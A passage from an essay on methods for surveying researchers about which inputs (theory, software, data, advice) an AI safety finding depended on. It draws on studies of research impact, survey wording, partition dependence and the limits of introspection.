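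A check on Hindsight's reliability couldn't detect the problem, because it compared two teams that had both been told to stop looking for events at the same date. The teams separately studied the same torpedo, the Mark 46. One investigated almost 40% more events than the other, and its list included about 90% of the events on the shorter list. The two lists also gave essentially the same picture of who had paid for the research and who had done it. These similarities are reassuring about the teams' work.

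Medicine had a similar dispute. In 1976 Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published a study in *Science* of the research behind ten major medical advances. Of the key articles they judged essential, 62% came from basic research, and 41% of all essential articles had no clinical aim at the time. Supporters of basic research often cited these figures. In *From Bedside to Bench* (2003), Grant, Green and Mason tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies and concluded that, as reported, it was "not repeatable, reliable or valid". According to Times Higher Education's *Key basic research study proves fatally ambiguous* (2003), the problem was the ambiguity of the original method.

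Grant and colleagues then developed their own method. They had experts choose the five most important advances in the specialty through a Delphi survey, in which a panel answers in several rounds and sees the group's earlier answers in between. They used publication databases to find the research behind these advances. That research came about 17 years before the advances, and only 2% to 21% of it was basic. They warned readers not to make too much of this, since the new method had serious limitations. Their study also covered a different part of medicine, so it doesn't show that the true figure for Comroe and Dripps's ten advances was below 62%.

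The failure to repeat the study is more damaging, because it means a second team couldn't apply the original rules for what counted as essential or basic. Seven years later, *In defense of “The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science”* (2010), a post by the advocacy group Speaking of Research, still called the study a classic.

Designers of an AI safety survey should choose a span that fits the funder's decision. Three years may be enough for a choice between two software libraries. A decision about theory needs a longer span, and Mansfield's limit of fifteen years, which was generous for industry, might still exclude some of the mathematics. The survey would also miss the sycophancy team's theory paper if it asked only about inputs that were new to this project and the team had used the same ideas in its last one. It is probably safest to ask for each input's approximate date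 and report the credit under both a short and a long span, so that readers can see how much more credit theory gets under the long one. Even then, respondents may not mention a theory they have absorbed so thoroughly that they no longer notice it.

### Chains of dependence

Going further back in time usually also means including more indirect inputs. The sycophancy team used a library that wraps model code from Hugging Face, and that code relies on more general software. Should credit for the finding go to the library, the code beneath it, or both?

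If the question is about necessity, both count, because a finding that needed the library also needed whatever the library couldn't have existed without. But this quickly becomes useless, because the chain continues down to programming languages and electricity. Hindsight excluded anything from before 1945 and anything the previous weapon already had. A survey needs a similar rule, and a sensible one might be to count only things the funder could plausibly pay for. That would exclude electricity but keep a poorly funded package that the library depends on.

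The first author can't be expected to know about that package. She can describe how her team used the library, but the library's maintainers know how much work it would have taken them to replace the code underneath. Designers could therefore ask researchers only about inputs they used directly, and ask the makers of those inputs the same questions. They should keep the two sets of answers separate, because if the library and Hugging Face's code each get full credit for the finding, adding the two together counts the same help twice.

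How finely a survey divides the chain also matters. Isenson admitted that one Hindsight investigator could see several events where another saw a single advance. Similarly, a respondent who lists a library, its tutorials and its maintainer's advice gives the library three entries, while one who lists only the library gives it one. Designers can group these entries afterwards, but they need to decide how before they see which inputs the grouping favours.

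Inputs near the bottom of a chain tend to support many results, which is easy to miss in a small sample of results. More than 80% of Hindsight's events had been used in more than one weapon system, but *Project HINDSIGHT* estimates that only about 20% had been used in more than one of the 20 systems the teams studied. Isenson concluded that any measure of an advance's value would have to either add up its contributions to every system that used it or divide its cost among those systems.

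The library, for example, saved the sycophancy team only two weeks of coding, so the first author would rightly call it replaceable. But if it saved 100 teams two weeks each, it saved almost four years of work in total. A survey of focal results can estimate the time saved per team, but the funder needs another source for the number of teams.

### Who answers, and how many

Surveys in this field are small, so chance alone can move the results a long way. Suppose that 22 people respond, as many as in the 2022 survey of alignment researchers' tools, and that 11 of them name a particular tool. A common way to express the uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true share in about 95% of random samples. If *p* is the share in the sample and *n* the number of respondents, the interval is

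(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95%. With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 22, this gives 0.5 ± 0.19, or from about 31% to 69%. The tool could be something that a third of researchers would name or something that two thirds would.

Rare inputs are even harder to estimate. If none of the 22 respondents mentions a certain dataset, the interval still runs from zero to about 15%, so that share of researchers might depend on it. With 125 respondents, the interval for a tool that half of them name narrows to between 41% and 59%. Co-authors who answer about the same project add less information than this calculation assumes, because their answers aren't independent.

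The interval also assumes that the respondents are a random sample, which volunteers aren't. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) reported on about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all of whom had seen a post about the survey on the forum LessWrong. AE Studio, where all three work, does its own alignment research and gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. The respondents were most excited about interpretability and about evaluations, which test what models can do, and least excited about theory.

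One reader, who had started the survey and given up, doubted that the respondents were the people most readers would imagine. The reader expected them to be more junior, less involved in the field and less protective of their time, and expected any leaders among them to run small or informal organisations. This was partly because busy researchers would be unlikely to spend time on a survey from a company few of them knew.

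The AE Studio team replied with a list of respondents' employers that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. About 80% of the respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. The team also pointed out that $40 for 15 minutes comes to $160 an hour.

The list of employers is weak evidence, since a single respondent from OpenAI is enough to put OpenAI on it. The figures for funding and experience are better evidence, and make it hard to dismiss the respondents as hobbyists. But Berg and colleagues report that only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more, so the critic was at least partly right about seniority, though 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. Settling the matter would require a list of everyone in the field to compare the respondents with.

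The dispute matters for a survey of inputs because people at different career stages rely on different things. Newcomers probably depend more on tutorials and public tools, while senior researchers may have better access to private models and to each other. The recruitment channel can also be one of the inputs being surveyed. If designers post their survey on LessWrong, the respondents will be people who read LessWrong, and they'll give the forum more credit than a random sample would. Recruiting through a library's support channel would inflate the library's credit in the same way.

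Staff at companies that keep their research private may be willing to answer but unable to name the internal models and software they used. The results then omit those inputs, which makes public tools look more important by comparison. Survey designers could recover some of this information by accepting "an internal tool" as an answer and asking how important it was. At the least, they can record how many people declined and where they worked.

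The Hindsight team that studied the Minuteman II missile found companies happy to report their contributions, because they hoped for more business. Government laboratories had often changed staff and lacked the time, records and motive to do the same. In AI safety, a company that has released a popular tool may respond just as readily, while the researchers who wrote an old theory paper may have moved on to other work.

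When the population is small, designers can put limits on the error from non-response without assuming anything about the people who didn't reply. Suppose only 30 researchers have ever worked on some narrow problem, 22 of them respond, and 11 name the tool. The true share is 11 out of 30 (37%) if none of the other eight would have named it, and 19 out of 30 (63%) if all of them would have. In a field of 300, the same 22 answers would leave a range from 4% to 96%. For the narrow problem, writing to the missing eight again is well worth the effort, since each further reply narrows the range by about three percentage points.

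## How the wording of the question sets the credit

The wording of a question can change which input gets the most credit, even when the result, the respondent and her memory of the project stay the same. Suppose a funder asks the sycophancy finding's first author five questions in one sitting. The first is unprompted, and the other four come with a list of the five inputs.

- What work from outside your project did this finding depend on?
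- Which of the following did you use?
- How much did each of them influence your research choices, from 1 to 5?
- How would you divide 100 points among them for their contribution to the finding?
- Could you have got the finding without each of them, given three more months?

Her answers are invented.

| Input | Named from memory? | Ticked as used? | Influence (1–5) | Points | Possible without it? |
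|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | No | Yes | 2 | 10 | Yes, with another open model |
| Library | No | Yes | 1 | 9 | Yes, two weeks later |
| Sparse autoencoders | Yes | Yes | 4 | 27 | Probably not |
| Theory paper | Yes | No | 4 | 34 | Probably |
| Colleague's suggestion | No | Yes | 4 | 20 | Can't say |

All of these answers are honest. The sparse autoencoders do well throughout, but the ticks and the points would lead a funder to opposite choices between the library and the theory paper. Funders should therefore choose the question that fits their decision before they see any answers.

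### Listing from memory and ticking boxes

An unprompted question measures which inputs a respondent thinks of and considers worth naming. Its advantage is that designers don't need to know the inputs in advance. Hettrick (2014), in *It's impossible to conduct research without software*, reported on a survey of 417 researchers at 15 British universities, who together used 566 different software packages, too many for a checklist of reasonable length. Only 20% of respondents used Matlab, the most popular package, and some packages had a single user.

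The drawback is that it's hard to tell why someone left an input out. The first author didn't name the library, but she wouldn't deny using it if asked. The share of people who name an input is therefore best read as a minimum for the share who used it. The layout of the form probably matters too, since people given three blank lines tend to list three inputs.

A checklist keeps respondents from omitting the inputs it lists. But people can easily tick a box for something they barely used, so a checklist favours inputs that many people used slightly. It also favours inputs that the designer thought of. Seeing a name on a list can change how it ranks a lot. Open Philanthropy rose more than ten places once respondents to its 2020 survey worked from a list. Asking the unprompted question before showing the list at least prevents respondents from taking their answers from it.

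In a survey of inputs, the definition above the list matters as much as the items. Hettrick's team defined research software as software that generates, processes or analyses results for publication. They excluded word processors and web searches but included even a few lines of code the respondent had written. By this definition, 92% of respondents used research software. Since 56% developed their own, some of the 92% may have relied mainly on code that no funder of shared tools could claim credit for. A survey of inputs would have to add "made outside your project" to the definition, which would presumably lower the figure.

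### A rating scale with described points

Ratings let respondents say how much an input mattered. If the scale uses labels such as "very important", each respondent has to decide what the label means. An anchored scale describes each point, so two people who choose the same number are more likely to mean the same thing.

The largest test of such a scale is a survey by Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022), reported in *How status of research papers affects the way they are read*. In early 2018 they emailed 63,049 corresponding authors of papers from 2015 and asked each about two references in the author's own paper. About 15% completed the survey, providing answers from 9,380 authors about 17,154 references across 15 fields, from oncology to linguistics.

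They wanted obscure references as well as famous ones, so within each field they ranked papers from 2000, 2005 and 2010 by number of citations and drew five from every percentile. They then drew papers from 2015 that cited these, and asked each citing paper's author about the cited paper first. They usually picked the second reference at random from the citing paper's reference list, keeping to the same field and year where they could.

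The question was "How much did this reference influence the research choices in your paper?" *Status drives how we cite* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the article, gives the wording of the five answers. The table paraphrases the answers and adds where the sycophancy finding's inputs might go.

| Rating | Description | Sycophancy finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very minor | The paper would have been very similar without it | Library |
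| 2, minor | It influenced a small part, such as sentences in the discussion | Open-weight model |
| 3, moderate | It influenced an important part, such as an additional analysis | None |
| 4, major | It influenced a core part, such as the choice of theory or method | Sparse autoencoders, theory paper, colleague's suggestion |
| 5, very major | It motivated the entire project | None |

After the team removed references to the respondents' own work, 54% of the references were rated 1 or 2, and only 17.6% were rated 4 or 5. A funder who took every citation as a sign of real influence would be wrong about most of them. The 54% may be slightly too high for an ordinary reference list, because the team sampled evenly from every percentile, which gives lightly cited papers more weight than they have in practice.

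Lightly cited papers also had less influence per citation. The estimated chance that a reference had major or very major influence was 6.2% if it had one citation, 15.6% if it had 1,000 and 20.6% if it had 10,000. The estimates compare the two references that each author rated, so generous raters who happened to cite famous papers can't explain the difference. In many fields the chance hardly changed between 0 and 100 citations, a range that probably includes most papers. Teplitskiy and colleagues therefore consider citation counts a reasonable guide to the total influence of most papers, but an underestimate for the most famous ones.

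The same answers can look trivial or important depending on how an analyst summarises them. Between one citation and 10,000, average influence rose by only about half a point on a five-point scale, or about 0.13 points for each tenfold increase, but the chance of major influence more than tripled. Averages also hide disagreement, since an input that half the respondents rate 1 and half rate 5 has a mean of 3, the same as one that everybody finds moderately useful. A funder looking for the foundations of a field would do better to report the share of 4s and 5s.

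There is some evidence that the ratings reflect actual influence. Teplitskiy and colleagues also asked authors when they had first learned about each reference. They rated references they knew before the project began about one point higher for influence than those they found while drafting the paper. This makes sense, because a team has made most of its choices by the drafting stage. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the same person supplied both answers and may have wanted them to agree.

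None of the 15 fields was computer science, and the respondents rated only papers they had cited. The scale would be a problem in a survey that also covers software and models, because its lowest point describes what would have happened without the reference, while the other four describe how much of the paper the reference influenced. The open-weight model influenced few of the team's choices, but there would have been no finding without some open model, and no point on the scale covers this. For tools and datasets, designers could add a separate scale of work saved, from nothing through days, weeks and months to "we couldn't have done it ourselves".

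### What hiding the citation counts tested

People may report more influence from prestigious work because doing so sounds better. Teplitskiy and colleagues tested this with an experiment inside the survey. They showed a random 15% of respondents a line stating how often the reference had been cited and how it ranked among papers from the same field and year. The team reasoned that if respondents already favoured prestigious work, reminding them of a paper's standing should make them favour it more.

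Respondents rated the quality of references from 1 to 99, with 50 for the typical paper in the field. For references in the less cited half, seeing the citation count lowered ratings for overall quality by 2.9 points, significance by 3.6, novelty by 3.7 and generalisability by 4.9. Ratings of validity fell by 2.1 points, which could have been chance. Seeing the count did not substantially raise ratings for references in the more cited half.

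Seeing a paper's citation count barely changed how much influence respondents reported. According to *Supplementary information for How status of research papers affects the way they are read and cited*, the change was −0.006 points for the less cited half of papers, with a standard error of 0.056. The effect for the more cited half differed from this by 0.023, with a standard error of 0.066. Teplitskiy and colleagues concluded that respondents' wishes to look good or be consistent had biased the answers relatively little.

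The 95% interval for the effect on reported influence in the less cited half runs from about −0.12 to 0.10 points, or roughly a tenth of a standard deviation either way. The effects on quality were between 0.15 and 0.23 standard deviations, so an effect of that size on reported influence is unlikely.

Small biases could still matter, because the difference they might explain is also small. Among respondents who saw no citation counts, references in the more cited half scored only about 0.10 points higher for influence than those in the less cited half. The interval for how much the counts changed this gap runs from −0.11 to 0.15, so showing the counts could have closed the gap or more than doubled it without the experiment detecting it.

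Both groups had also already cited the papers and could see the authors and the journal. Anyone who knew that a paper was famous could be biased by this without a reminder. That bias would be the same in both groups, so comparing them would not reveal it. Teplitskiy and colleagues therefore say that their estimates of the effects on quality are probably too low. The same argument applies equally to reported influence.

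The contrast between quality and influence is also weaker evidence than it seems. A paper's citation rank is some evidence of its quality relative to others in the field, so a sensible respondent might revise a quality rating after seeing it, but it is no evidence of what happened in the respondent's own project. Because the experiment varied only the display of citation counts, it couldn't detect respondents who forgot an influence, played one down to seem original, or repeated the account of the project they had given in print. The experiment therefore supports using the anchored question but doesn't show that the answers are accurate.

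### What "impossible without" means

Small differences in wording matter a lot in necessity questions. Hettrick's article is titled "It's impossible to conduct research without software, say 7 out of 10 UK researchers", but 70% of respondents had agreed to the statement "It would not be practical to conduct my work without software". Work can be impractical because it would take too much time or money, yet still be possible. Five weeks earlier, before the results were out, Hettrick had already used the stronger word in *Researchers both rely on software* (2014), writing that nearly every significant advance of the past 30 years would have been impossible without software. He worked for the Software Sustainability Institute, which helps researchers with software and promotes understanding of it.

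Nangia and Katz (2017), in *Surveying the U.S. National Postdoctoral Association Regarding Software Use and Training*, adapted the British questions for American postdocs. Of the respondents, 63% said they couldn't do their research without research software, 31% said they could with more effort, and 6% said working without it would make no significant difference. The wording is inconsistent here too. Nangia and Katz wrote "could not" in the summary, but in the results section they wrote that working without the software would not be practical.

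If Nangia and Katz had offered only "yes" and "no", the 31% who chose the middle answer would have had to choose one of those, and the share who needed software could have been anything from 63% to 94%. Both surveys had response rates of only about 3%, and people who care about software were presumably more likely to reply.

Nangia and Katz found it puzzling that about 5% of the men said they used no research software, but only 2% said that losing it would make no difference to their work. A postdoc who runs no software may still depend on a colleague who does, or people may have understood "software" more broadly in the later question. Designers could find out which explanation is right by asking a few respondents to explain their answers before the survey goes out.

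For a funder, the larger problem is that the questions in both surveys covered all research software at once. Nothing can replace the whole category, but many individual packages have rivals. Some Matlab users could presumably switch to R, which was the second most popular package in the British survey. The 70% therefore doesn't show that any particular package is necessary. An input generally looks more necessary when the question defines it more broadly, so comparing "interpretability software" with one named theory paper favours the software. Comparing one library with one paper would be fairer.

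Even for a single input, "without it" can mean different things when substitutes exist. The first author can judge what her own team would have done without the library, but can only guess whether someone else would have published a similar one.

In the article, Hettrick imagines that all software magically disappears, which is a question about losing something people already rely on. A funder deciding whether to keep paying to maintain a software library needs to know what its loss would do. To judge whether an old grant for the library was worthwhile, the funder needs to know what would have happened if it had never been written. The answers could be very different, because teams that would have to rewrite their code if the library vanished tomorrow might have grown used to something else if it had never existed.

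Mansfield asked firms to imagine that academic research had never taken place, and they estimated long delays. One of his explanations was that industrial researchers often had little or no incentive to do the kind of work academics did, because it seemed of little direct use or because firms couldn't capture the benefits. A funder could likewise ask who else had a reason to produce a given input. AI companies have their own reasons to build tools for inspecting models, so a substitute for such a tool may be more likely than one for a theory paper, though this is a guess.

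His separate category for innovations that received "very substantial aid" shows how a middle answer can affect a ranking. The table gives the percentages of new products in three industries.

| Industry | Not possible without substantial delay | Very substantial aid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments | 16% | 5% | 21% |
| Metals | 13% | 9% | 22% |
| Information processing | 11% | 17% | 28% |

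Information processing comes last if only innovations that needed academic research count, and first if those it merely aided count too. The samples were small, with six metals firms and seven instrument makers, so the true order is uncertain. But even with perfect data, a funder would have to choose whether to count the aided innovations. When Mansfield estimated the return to society from academic research, he treated half of the aided innovations as having needed the research and got 28% a year. Leaving out all the aided innovations reduced the figure to 23%.

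He later gathered similar data from 77 firms for 1986–1994. Again, more than 10% of new products and processes could not have appeared without substantial delay. The two periods could be compared because he had defined necessity by a fixed delay. A funder that plans to repeat a survey should likewise keep the wording the same, including any middle answer.

A more precise question about the sycophancy finding might be, "If these sparse autoencoders had never been published, but you'd had the same people and budget, when would you have reached the same main conclusion?" The answer options could be "at about the same time", "up to three months later", "more than three months later", "probably never" and "I can't say". A follow-up could ask what the team would have used instead. If the researcher names a specific substitute, the funder can check whether it existed at the time.

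### Dividing 100 points

A share question forces respondents to choose, since giving one input more credit means giving another less. The answers look like percentages that a funder could apply directly to a budget, so their faults can do more harm. The answers don't show how much outside inputs mattered altogether unless the list has a row for the team's own work. They also depend on how the designer divides the list into rows.

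Psychologists call this *partition dependence*. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) found that people asked to assign probabilities to a set of events leaned towards giving every listed event the same probability. Fox and Clemen suggested that people typically start from equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know.

In one of their studies, summarised in *To Buy or How Much to Buy?*, people judged how likely a particular business school was to come first in a magazine's ranking. They thought it more likely when the only other option was "all the rest" than when the school was one of six options. The same summary mentions that investors were more likely to put money into a fund with its own row than into one that was part of a group.

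A simple formula expresses the idea for a share question:

reported share = λ × (rows for the input ÷ all rows) + (1 − λ) × believed share

The believed share is the share the respondent would give the input if the layout had no effect. λ (lambda) measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly the layout shifts her answers towards equal shares for every row. At 0 she ignores the layout, and at 1 she gives every row the same share. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (2008) uses a similar weighted sum for judgements of probability.

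Suppose the first author believes that theory deserves 40% of the credit, and that λ is 0.3, a value invented for illustration. If theory is one row of five, she reports 0.3 × 1/5 + 0.7 × 40%, which is 34%. If the designer instead splits theory into three rows, say the superposition paper, a tutorial on it and an earlier essay with the same idea, theory has three of the seven rows. She then reports 0.3 × 3/7 + 0.7 × 40%, or about 41%, although her belief hasn't changed.

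The layout can also reverse a ranking. The respondent believes that the sparse autoencoders deserve 30% of the credit and that theory deserves more. If the autoencoders get three of the seven rows (for the trained parameters, the documentation and a website for browsing features) and theory gets only one, the autoencoders come out at about 34% and theory at 32%. Small inputs gain the most in proportion. An input that she thinks deserves 5% gets 9.5% just by having its own row in a list of five.

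Nobody seems to have measured λ for research credit. The closest experiment is probably *Partition Dependence in Financial Aid Distribution to Income Categories* (Xing, Williams and colleagues, 2020), in which participants used their own judgement to divide limited financial aid among income groups, much as respondents divide credit in a share question. A researcher who knows her project well might rely less on the layout than someone guessing at a ranking, so 0.3 could be too high. Partition dependence also doesn't appear everywhere. Zax, Bass and colleagues ran three experiments with 300 participants, who chose candy from several bowls, and found no clear evidence that the grouping changed their choices, though they didn't dispute that the effect exists elsewhere.

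Warning people about the grouping may not remove its effect. Williams and colleagues (2020) report that in the financial aid research the effect remained strong even when researchers showed participants both ways of dividing the income groups and stressed that the division was arbitrary.

A balanced list, with the same number of rows for each input, is more promising for a funder who wants to compare theory, software, data and advice. According to the formula, equal rows don't remove the pull towards equal shares, but they stop it from favouring any one input, so the inputs are ranked correctly. The differences between them still shrink. With λ at 0.3, a believed gap of 30 points becomes 21 in the answers, so a funder who used the answers to set budgets would spread the money too evenly. An "anything else" row needs particular care, because everything the designer forgot has to share it.

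Designers can also vary the grouping by showing half the respondents theory as one of five rows and the other half theory split into three of seven rows. If the average shares given to theory are 34% and 41%, dividing the gap between them by the difference in row shares (3/7 − 1/5, or about 0.23) gives a λ of roughly 0.3. Solving the formula with that λ gives a believed share of about 40%.

This works poorly in a small field. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, two groups of 50 would estimate λ to within about ±0.34, which is too wide to distinguish a λ of 0.3 from zero. Reducing the margin to ±0.1 would take nearly 600 people in each group. Most people running AI safety surveys would have to settle for reporting the answers under both groupings and distrusting any ranking that changes between them.

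Putting the rows in random order deals with a different problem, that people may treat items differently depending on where they appear. Teplitskiy and colleagues randomly reversed the order of the answer choices, but they always asked about the reference from the percentile draw first. Authors rated it about 0.28 points lower for influence than the second reference, even after the team adjusted for citations and the author's expertise. That is twice the effect of a tenfold increase in citations. The cause may be the order or the different ways the team picked the two references. Shuffling the references for each author would have shown which.

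## What researchers forget or never notice

Better wording helps respondents report what they know about their inputs, but they may have forgotten some inputs and never known about others. Suppose the sycophancy finding's first author gives the library no credit. She may have forgotten it because she set it up in the first week and then worked through her own scripts, in which case a reminder would fix her answer. A reminder wouldn't fix it if she never knew about the library because a co-author wrote the code that called it, or if she remembers the library but wrongly believes she could have written a replacement in an afternoon.

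### Noticed, then forgotten

Some of the best evidence on forgetting comes from *How scientists think*, in which the psychologist Dunbar describes a year he spent in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. He followed 19 research projects, recorded the laboratories' weekly meetings, and interviewed the presenting scientists before and after them. When he later asked the scientists how a concept had developed, they often couldn't remember the steps. The recordings gave a much more complete account than interviews, notebooks or papers did.

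Dunbar paid particular attention to analogies, in which a scientist uses knowledge of one case to explain or change an idea about another. For example, a scientist might guess what a malaria gene does from what a similar gene does in clams. He counted 99 analogies in 16 meetings. In interviews after the meetings, the scientists rarely remembered them, though he doesn't give a figure.

Many of these analogies drew on what a survey would count as inputs. The scientists found 31 of them by searching a database for genes with similar sequences. Another 22 referred to earlier experiments in the same laboratory, some presumably from other projects.

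Dunbar was taping one meeting when the group made a discovery. A postdoc had expected one kind of immune cell to go to the heart and another to the joints, but he found both kinds in both places. When the head of the lab asked what the cells had in common, the postdoc drew an analogy to a colleague's experiments. Others built on his answer, and by the end the group had replaced one biological mechanism with two, one for entering an organ and one for starting the disease there.

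Dunbar asked the postdoc how the discovery was made, first after one week and again after one month, three months and nine months. The postdoc never mentioned the analogies from the meeting, or that the group had worked out the answer together. He had drawn one of those analogies himself, so he must have noticed it at the time.

This is one person's memory of one afternoon, and he might have recognised the analogies if Dunbar had shown him a list instead of asking an unprompted question. He might also have taken the question as a request for the scientific reasoning and left out who said what. But if he did forget, he forgot within a week, so a funder would have gained nothing by surveying him three months after the project instead of nine.

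Dunbar's explanation is that people use analogies as scaffolding and discard them once the new idea no longer needs them. The last step then looks like the cause of the whole discovery. If he is right, a survey will miss inputs that a team used early and then dropped. The sycophancy team might have tried a published probing method first, learned from its failure which layers to look at, and then left it out of both the paper and their survey answers.

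Routine use is hard to remember because each occasion resembles the last. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined studies that compared people's own accounts of their digital media use, mostly on phones, with automatic logs. Across 66 comparisons from 44 studies, the correlation between the two was 0.38 (95% interval 0.33 to 0.42), where 1 would mean that the answers tracked the logs perfectly and 0 that they were unrelated.

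To see how weak this is, take two people who report different amounts of use. If reported and logged use both followed bell curves, the chance that the one who reports more really is the heavier user would be

½ + arcsin(*r*)/π,

where *r* is the correlation. For 0.38 this gives about 62%, when tossing a coin would give 50%. The figure is only rough, because real usage data probably don't follow bell curves.

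Such errors mostly didn't cancel out across respondents. A group's average answer was within 5% of the logged average in only three of 49 comparisons. Of the others, 23 were too high and 23 too low, so no standard correction would have fixed them. If researchers overestimate their use of one library and underestimate their use of another, the survey could rank the two in the wrong order.

Phone use is only loosely comparable to the use of research software. People pick up their phones dozens of times a day while doing something else, whereas a researcher may spend whole afternoons with one library. The phone logs are also imperfect, since some count background activity. Above all, the people in these studies had to estimate amounts, and a researcher can know that she used a library without knowing how many hours she spent with it. The evidence therefore counts against questions about hours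 or shares of working time much more than against a simple checklist. It is also a reason for caution about the 2022 survey of alignment researchers, whose respondents estimated how much of their week they spent on conversation or programming.

### Never noticed

A person can also use an input without noticing it. In *Reasoning in Humans*, Maier (1931) hung two cords from the ceiling of a large room and asked people to tie the ends together. No one could reach one cord while holding the other. Several solutions were easy, such as pulling the second cord in with a pole. The difficult one was to tie a weight to the cord in the middle of the room, swing it like a pendulum, and catch it while holding the other cord.

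When people got stuck, usually after at least ten minutes, Maier walked past the middle cord on his way to the window and set it swaying slightly, as if by accident. If that didn't work, he handed them a pair of pliers and said they needed nothing else.

Of 61 people, 24 found the pendulum solution without help, 23 found it after a hint, and 14 never did. Those 23 solved it an average of 42 seconds after the hint that worked, yet only seven of them said the swaying cord had helped. Most of the rest agreed that Maier might have moved it but said they had paid no attention. Four insisted they hadn't seen it move.

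The 16 people who gave the swaying cord no credit could have been right that the hint made no difference, so Maier gave another 55 people unlimited time and no hints. Of those who found the pendulum solution, 80% did so in the first ten minutes. If the 24 who succeeded unaided in the main experiment were also about 80% of those who would eventually have solved it, about six more would have done so without a hint. Even if all six were among the 16, about ten of the 16 were wrong. The groups were small, so this estimate is rough, but it would have to be far off for most of the denials to be true.

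Whether people credited the hint also depended on how they reached the solution. Six of the seven people who first thought of making the cord swing and only later of adding a weight credited the hint, compared with one of the 16 who thought of the whole solution at once. This suggests that researchers will more reliably credit an input that gave them something to work on for a while than one that set off a complete idea.

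Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, made Maier's result part of a much broader argument that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. When asked why they did something, people name a plausible cause based on their general beliefs about what usually causes such things. Their answers are correct when the real cause was both noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise.

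In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, almost everybody denied that it had influenced them.

If Nisbett and Wilson are right, the first author's account of her finding may be no better than an informed outsider's guess. She would credit the sparse autoencoders because interpretability researchers know that they help people find features. A survey would then mostly collect the field's beliefs about what is useful, and familiar kinds of input would get more credit than a chance remark.

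Smith and Miller raised several good objections in a 1978 reply. They complained that nothing could prove the argument wrong, since a correct report can always count as a lucky guess. They also found inappropriate statistical tests in several of the studies, and their reanalysis of one gave clear evidence that people did have access to their own mental processes. They recommended asking under what conditions people have such access, which is also the more useful question for a survey designer.

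In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), Adair and Spinner judged the review of earlier research selective. They thought the experiments might have revealed what kind of answer the experimenters wanted. If a stranger asks a shopper why she chose one of several identical stockings, she will probably feel that she ought to have a reason. They also objected to treating agreement between participants and observers as evidence that participants lack access to their own cognitive processes. The first author and an outsider may agree about the sparse autoencoders because both are right.

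Nisbett and Wilson's use of Maier is open to criticism too. Maier showed a few people a weight twirling on a cord before he set the real cord swaying. They solved the problem only after the swaying but credited the twirling. Nisbett and Wilson called the twirling useless and took this mistaken credit as a sign that even correct reports of the swaying did not reflect real insight. But only three people were involved, and Maier, who had limited data, claimed only that the twirling was far less effective than the swaying.

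*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a more recent objection, that critics of introspection have confused a mental process with its causes, and introspection with looking back. A shopper may know how she went about choosing without knowing what influenced her choice. The objection may succeed in defending introspection, but it is less help to anyone running a survey of inputs, because respondents have to identify causes, and to do so months later.

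After these objections, a narrower claim still seems right: researchers can explain their deliberate choices better than they can explain where their ideas came from. A shopper choosing among identical stockings has no good reason to report, whereas researchers often choose an input deliberately and argue about it with their co-authors. The first author can probably say quite reliably why the team used Gemma models, but she is much less likely to know what gave her the idea to look at what the model does just before it agrees with a user.

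### Theories too familiar to credit

A whole field can forget an input. The sociologist Robert Merton called this *obliteration by incorporation*. An idea becomes such common knowledge that people use it without naming its source, and eventually without knowing it has one.

A theory loses credit gradually. Researchers first cite the original paper. Later they cite a review or tutorial that explains it, and newcomers read only that. Eventually the idea appears in papers without a citation, and people learn it from colleagues or from how a software library is set up. By then, more people may be using the theory than ever, but almost none of them credit it.

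The sycophancy team's theory paper could become an input that researchers use without noticing. The first author still names it when she lists inputs from memory. But in a few years, a student might look for directions in a model's activations rather than single neurons just because her library's tutorial does. She would never have read the paper, so if a checklist asked whether she used it, she would honestly answer no. A survey designer would do better to list the idea itself, here that models store features as overlapping directions, and have someone else trace its source.

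Familiarity also distorts researchers' answers about whether they needed an input. The first author thought her team could probably have reached its finding without the theory paper, because the idea was widely known. But the paper may be why the idea was widely known. If so, a funder can learn little from her answer about what would have happened if nobody had written the paper.

Researchers overlook mainly the most successful theories, which they use without naming them. They still name a new or disputed theory, because they have to say which one they are using. A funder who compares theory with software could therefore see the credit given to recent, contested work and miss the older work that everybody relies on. Researchers overlook basic software in the same way.

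### Remembered, but misjudged

People can remember an input clearly and still be wrong about what it did. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 81 students memorised word pairs and then answered questions such as naming a detergent. The pair "ocean" and "moon" was meant to make them think of the brand Tide. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled how often students gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20%.

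Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave a pair as a reason for an answer. Instead, they said Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters asked directly whether the pairs had influenced them, about a third said the pairs probably had.

The direct question led students to report more influence, but their reports didn't match where the influence had occurred. For some of the expected answers, no one reported any influence. For another, about 2.4 times as many students reported being influenced as probably were. These ratios are unreliable because so few students were influenced for each answer, but they show why a prompted question can increase the credit an input gets without making that credit more accurate.

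People can be wrong even about whether a tool helped them. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with experienced open-source developers working on projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI tools. The developers took longer, on average, when they could use AI, although they had expected the tools to save them time and still believed afterwards that they had.

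That result applies to the tools of early 2025. METR's later data suggested a speed-up, but the experiment had become hard to run because many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI. If they held back the tasks where AI helped most, the later trial would have understated the benefit. The gap between what developers believed and what was measured in the first trial is still informative, because they had just finished the work and had no obvious reason to mislead anyone.

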